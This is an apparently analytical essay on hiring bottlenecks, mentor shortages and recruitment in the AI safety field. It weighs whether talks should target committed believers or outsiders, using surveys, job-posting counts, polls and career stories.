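The organisers of the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security reported that the leaders who attended broadly agreed, in their memos, that a shortage of talent, not funding, holds AI safety back. The organisers' survey didn't ask about this, so nobody knows how many of the 59 respondents would have agreed. It is also largely an employer's view, and when employers turn down most applicants, the applicants see a shortage of jobs instead.

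The field has still grown quickly. A few dozen people worked full time on reducing the dangers of advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours puts the growth at 3,000%, which means the number doubled about every 19 months. It credits some of the growth to public interest in language models and some to deliberate recruiting and training, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

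Employers still have trouble finding particular kinds of people. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of 38 people who run leading organisations. They struggled to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. A talk can reach people who already speak Mandarin. Several respondents thought that, for work other than technical research, people with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about AI from a course or fellowship.

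People who can supervise others are even scarcer. At the end of 2025, MATS Research, which runs a training fellowship for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described many talented beginners entering the field and too few senior people to train them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few beginners before the quality drops, so organisations hire people who need little supervision, even when they could afford to hire more people. MATS has an interest in showing that the field needs training programmes, but it had little to gain from reporting that beginners, whom it trains, have trouble finding jobs.

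If a senior researcher can supervise three beginners and plenty of beginners are waiting, recruiting the senior researcher adds four people to the field, while recruiting another beginner adds none. One Summit attendee similarly wrote that the field should concentrate on experienced people who can lead organisations and bring in others like themselves. The attendee also thought that most existing fellowships serve as internship programmes for the AI companies.

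### More applicants than places

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of only about 300 fellows training for other kinds of work, such as policy or running organisations.

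Few advertised jobs suit the beginners among them. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 openings at eight organisations on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Eight organisations are a small part of the field, but a wider count also suggests that jobs are scarce. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of the 80,000 Hours board, which listed an average of about 1,200 AI safety and security jobs a year across all levels of seniority. The number of postings has probably risen, and organisations also hire without advertising. Graduates of the best-known programmes still do well. MATS, for example, reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety.

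Experienced people also have trouble getting into AI safety. One set of interviews covered 18 professionals who were trying to move into the field and had 15 years of experience on average. One of them went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven no longer felt they could keep trying. An organisation had received 670 applications for a single job, yet some jobs stayed open for months. Most interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article on the field's hiring problems, so the interviews probably over-represent people with bad experiences.

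A freelance web designer tells a similar story in *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026). The designer was gripped by an online video about AI risk in late 2025. Over the next six months, they rebuilt one AI safety organisation's website without pay, led a redesign for another, took courses and went to an effective altruism conference in London. People at the conference confirmed that the field needed their skills. By June the designer had enough encouragement and some promising leads, but no paid contract.

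How much another applicant adds depends on how much better they are than the person who would otherwise get the job. 80,000 Hours thinks the gap between the best and second-best candidates is often large, so a strong newcomer can make a big difference even when hundreds of people apply. But one hiring manager in the interviews routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage, which suggests the gap is small. Such candidates may be weaker than they look, though. Another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly when given real work to try. If that is common, employers can be short of good candidates while rejecting hundreds of people who seem well qualified.

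### How the queue changes the argument

If a shortage of jobs and mentors is what limits the field's growth, a talk that makes people who already agree keener to join mostly adds to the number waiting for a place. This supports the critics of such talks. In the simple model of persuasion and recruitment, the shortage lowers the value of a recruit.

A talk may also produce fewer recruits than the model assumed. 80,000 Hours reports that courses run by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, have reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time jobs in AI safety. That number seems too high for a field of just over a thousand people in 2025, unless BlueDot uses a broader definition of such jobs or the field has grown a lot since. Most of these people might have entered the field anyway. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of them 10% more likely to do so,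 which would mean nearly 100 extra careers, or about one for every 70 students.

The 10% figure is illustrative, but BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes its AGI strategy course as taking 30 hours, and a one-hour lecture would presumably do less. If a lecture had a tenth of the course's effect, it would gain one recruit for every 700 believers. If it could still change the mind of one outsider in five, it would change 140 minds among 700 outsiders. Believers would then be the better audience only if one recruit were worth more than 140 changed minds.

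The queue also weakens part of the case for addressing outsiders. A student persuaded by a talk at a public library joins the same queue as one from the campus AI safety group. If changing minds matters only because some of those people will later look for jobs in the field, talks to both audiences lose value. Talks to outsiders keep their value only if changing minds helps in some other way, such as by affecting elections.

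Talks that keep people in the field are more valuable because, if a senior researcher who supervises three beginners leaves, the beginners may lose their places too.

Speakers can also direct believers towards work that too few of them consider. IAPS, an AI policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Someone waiting for a research job may never have thought of that kind of work, and a speaker can suggest it in one sentence.

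Since the field is shortest of experienced people, it might gain most from talks to professionals who haven't yet joined it. *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* describes what happened when a former Google employee appealed on LinkedIn in May 2026 to technology workers who had lost their jobs. Within 24 hours, people had booked 27 calls. The author had expected callers to be convinced about AI risk already, but many needed a basic introduction. By July one programme manager had won a place on a residency, several callers had applied for courses, and a candidate for an operations job had reached the late interview stages. So experienced outsiders do respond, but persuading them is only the first step. The author noted that the services that coach career changers had limited capacity.

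AI may reduce the need for beginners. MATS found that organisations expected to want fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, partly because senior engineers are better at spotting mistakes in AI-written code. Commenters on LessWrong argued about this under *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. One, who expected AI to outdo top human experts by 2028, would already put less effort into recruiting beginners. Another replied that newcomers can use AI to catch up, and that very little of the field's impact comes from its research anyway. If the first commenter's forecast is correct, recruiting first-year students as future researchers would be much less valuable, because someone who started a four-year degree in 2026 won't graduate until 2030.

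### Political support

The Summit's organisers asked attendees to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15% of the 58 people who answered. They may have thought research was important but already had enough people, which would fit the number of research fellows. The organisers had invited people who leaned towards one cluster of opinion, so other parts of the field may have different priorities.

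Attendees leaned very slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Nearly all of that lean came from people who didn't expect AI to be able to do most jobs until after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards putting in more resources.

Support for government control of AI is common among the American public. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

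These answers don't show that eight in ten Americans fear extinction. A truck driver in Minnesota told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he could want human control of AI for that reason alone. In the Existential Risk Observatory's latest survey, only about a third of Americans named AI as a possible cause of extinction.

Far fewer people put AI first when they vote. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters in the November midterm elections named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before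 U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes another survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. It also cites a poll in which 72% of people opposed an AI data centre in their community, so people can feel strongly about AI when it affects them directly.

The argument against persuading people who already agree therefore applies to much of the public as well. If eight in ten people already want the government to keep AI under control, a speaker gains little by winning over a ninth. Politicians are more likely to notice if some of the eight are mobilised to write letters, give money or change their votes over it. But most of the people a speaker would need to mobilise have probably never been to an AI risk talk. The audience at a union meeting, for example, might mostly want AI under human control without having heard why anyone thinks it could cause extinction, so a speaker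 there would be persuading and mobilising the same people.

Motivating believers is also more useful in politics than in research, because a campaign has no fixed number of places and people don't need a supervisor to phone a legislator. A speaker with an audience of 200 believers can ask all of them to call, even though most will never work in the field.

Campaigns also need people who know what to ask legislators for. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points to a need for experienced political operators, although it warns that there is very little public information on what policy organisations need. MATS found that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works and can't learn it from reading alone. Former legislative staff understand it, and a speaker is more likely to find them at a party conference than at a safety workshop.

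### How people found their way in

If talks often led people who already agreed to take up careers in the field, people who work in it should mention talks when they explain how they got there. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on preventing global catastrophes, or seemed likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Asya Bergal reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. The table shows them alongside results from the 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, which asked how people had first heard of the movement and what had helped them get involved.

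| Route | First heard of the movement this way (2024) | Important for getting involved (2024) | Among four biggest career influences (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contacts | 17.9% | 45% | Not reported |
| 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 59.2% | 20% |
| Local or university groups | About 8% | 30.6% | 25% (university groups only) |
| Effective altruism conferences | Very few | About 15% each for EA Global and EAGx | 12% |

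Individual talks barely appear in the survey results. In the 2024 survey, 3.3% of highly engaged people and 1.8% of the others had first heard of the movement from a TED talk, which most of them presumably watched online. Books, articles and blog posts accounted for 12.7%. The 2023 list of common influences has no entry for lectures, while 11% of people named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Talks may still have contributed, since university groups and conferences host them, but few people seem to remember a particular talk as having changed their career.

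Conferences introduce hardly anyone to the movement but help a fair number get more involved, as one would expect if they mainly affect people who already agree. In 2024, 24.9% of highly engaged respondents said EA Global had been important for getting involved, compared with 3.3% of less engaged respondents. But committed people are also more likely to attend, and the Melbourne study found no clear increase in involvement after a conference.

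Both surveys are biased towards some routes. Coefficient Giving ran its survey partly to evaluate programmes it had funded. 80,000 Hours referred 18.5% of the respondents to the 2024 survey, and excluding them lowers the share who called 80,000 Hours important from 59.2% to 53.2%. The 2024 survey's questions were also about effective altruism rather than AI risk.

Surveys of people interested in AI safety offer less evidence on this point. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone who helped run a survey in early 2021 guessed that half the respondents came from the audience of Robert Miles's videos, which indicates who saw the survey but not what first drew them in. The same person recalled that between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed without their knowing it. Like the residents near Three Mile Island who had never heard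 of the local group, these people needed information more than persuasion, and a speaker could have given it to them in a minute.

The effective altruism movement also changes the minds of people who join for other reasons. An earlier analysis found that about 60% of members who prioritized the long-term future had once prioritized a different cause. Someone who comes to one of its conferences to talk about malaria may therefore be easier to persuade than Thane Ruthenis's argument implies, though it may take years.

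Bergal also collected career stories, including that of Max, who had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime but didn't know anyone was working to make it go well. At a small retreat in 2022, he met a researcher who offered him a job as a teaching assistant on a machine-learning course. He stayed in the San Francisco area for six weeks instead of the three days he had planned. The course led to an internship, where he met the person who later hired him. Max didn't need persuading, and the retreat helped him because somebody there had work for him.

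Bergal suspects that people who had only read about the subject online start to see a career change as a real possibility when they meet others at the same stage. The stories fit that idea, but Bergal chose people who are now doing work Bergal considers important. Others may have gone to the same retreats and kept their old plans.

### Crowds and specialists

Most studies of mobilisation are about marches, petitions and volunteering, where numbers matter a great deal. In research, one person can matter far more than another. 80,000 Hours describes talent as "heavy-tailed", meaning that the best people achieve considerably more than their colleagues. Suppose a year of talks brings in 20 recruits, of whom 19 each contribute one unit of useful work and the other contributes 50. That one person does 72% of the work, and another 19 ordinary recruits would not make up for losing that person.

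A speaker who judges a talk by how many people it recruits could therefore make things worse without noticing. 80,000 Hours warns that the most capable listeners may be the easiest to put off, because they often have high standards and good alternatives. A rousing but careless talk might persuade five more people to sign up but convince the best mathematician in the audience that the field isn't serious.

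The findings about friendship apply better to AI safety, though partly for a different reason. The Freedom Summer volunteers had friends who were also going, which probably made it harder to back out. In AI safety, contacts also help people get hired. MATS found that employers rely mainly on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust, because hiring the wrong person is too risky when supervisors are so scarce. A project that two listeners start at a talk might lead to such a recommendation, but an hour's conversation afterwards won't.

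Mass movements are a much closer comparison for political campaigning, and they could also supply some of the people the field lacks. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims that hardly any groups outside AI safety contain experienced field-builders. When a reader questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they have no common job title or professional network. Another commenter disagreed, saying that tens of thousands of people do this work in environmental, labour, religious and other movements, and that many of their networks are on platforms such as LinkedIn. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group more than 130 years old, has about four million members and a chapter in every state. A speaker could meet some of these organisers by accepting an invitation from a Sierra Club chapter, but would still have to persuade them that AI risk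 deserves their time.
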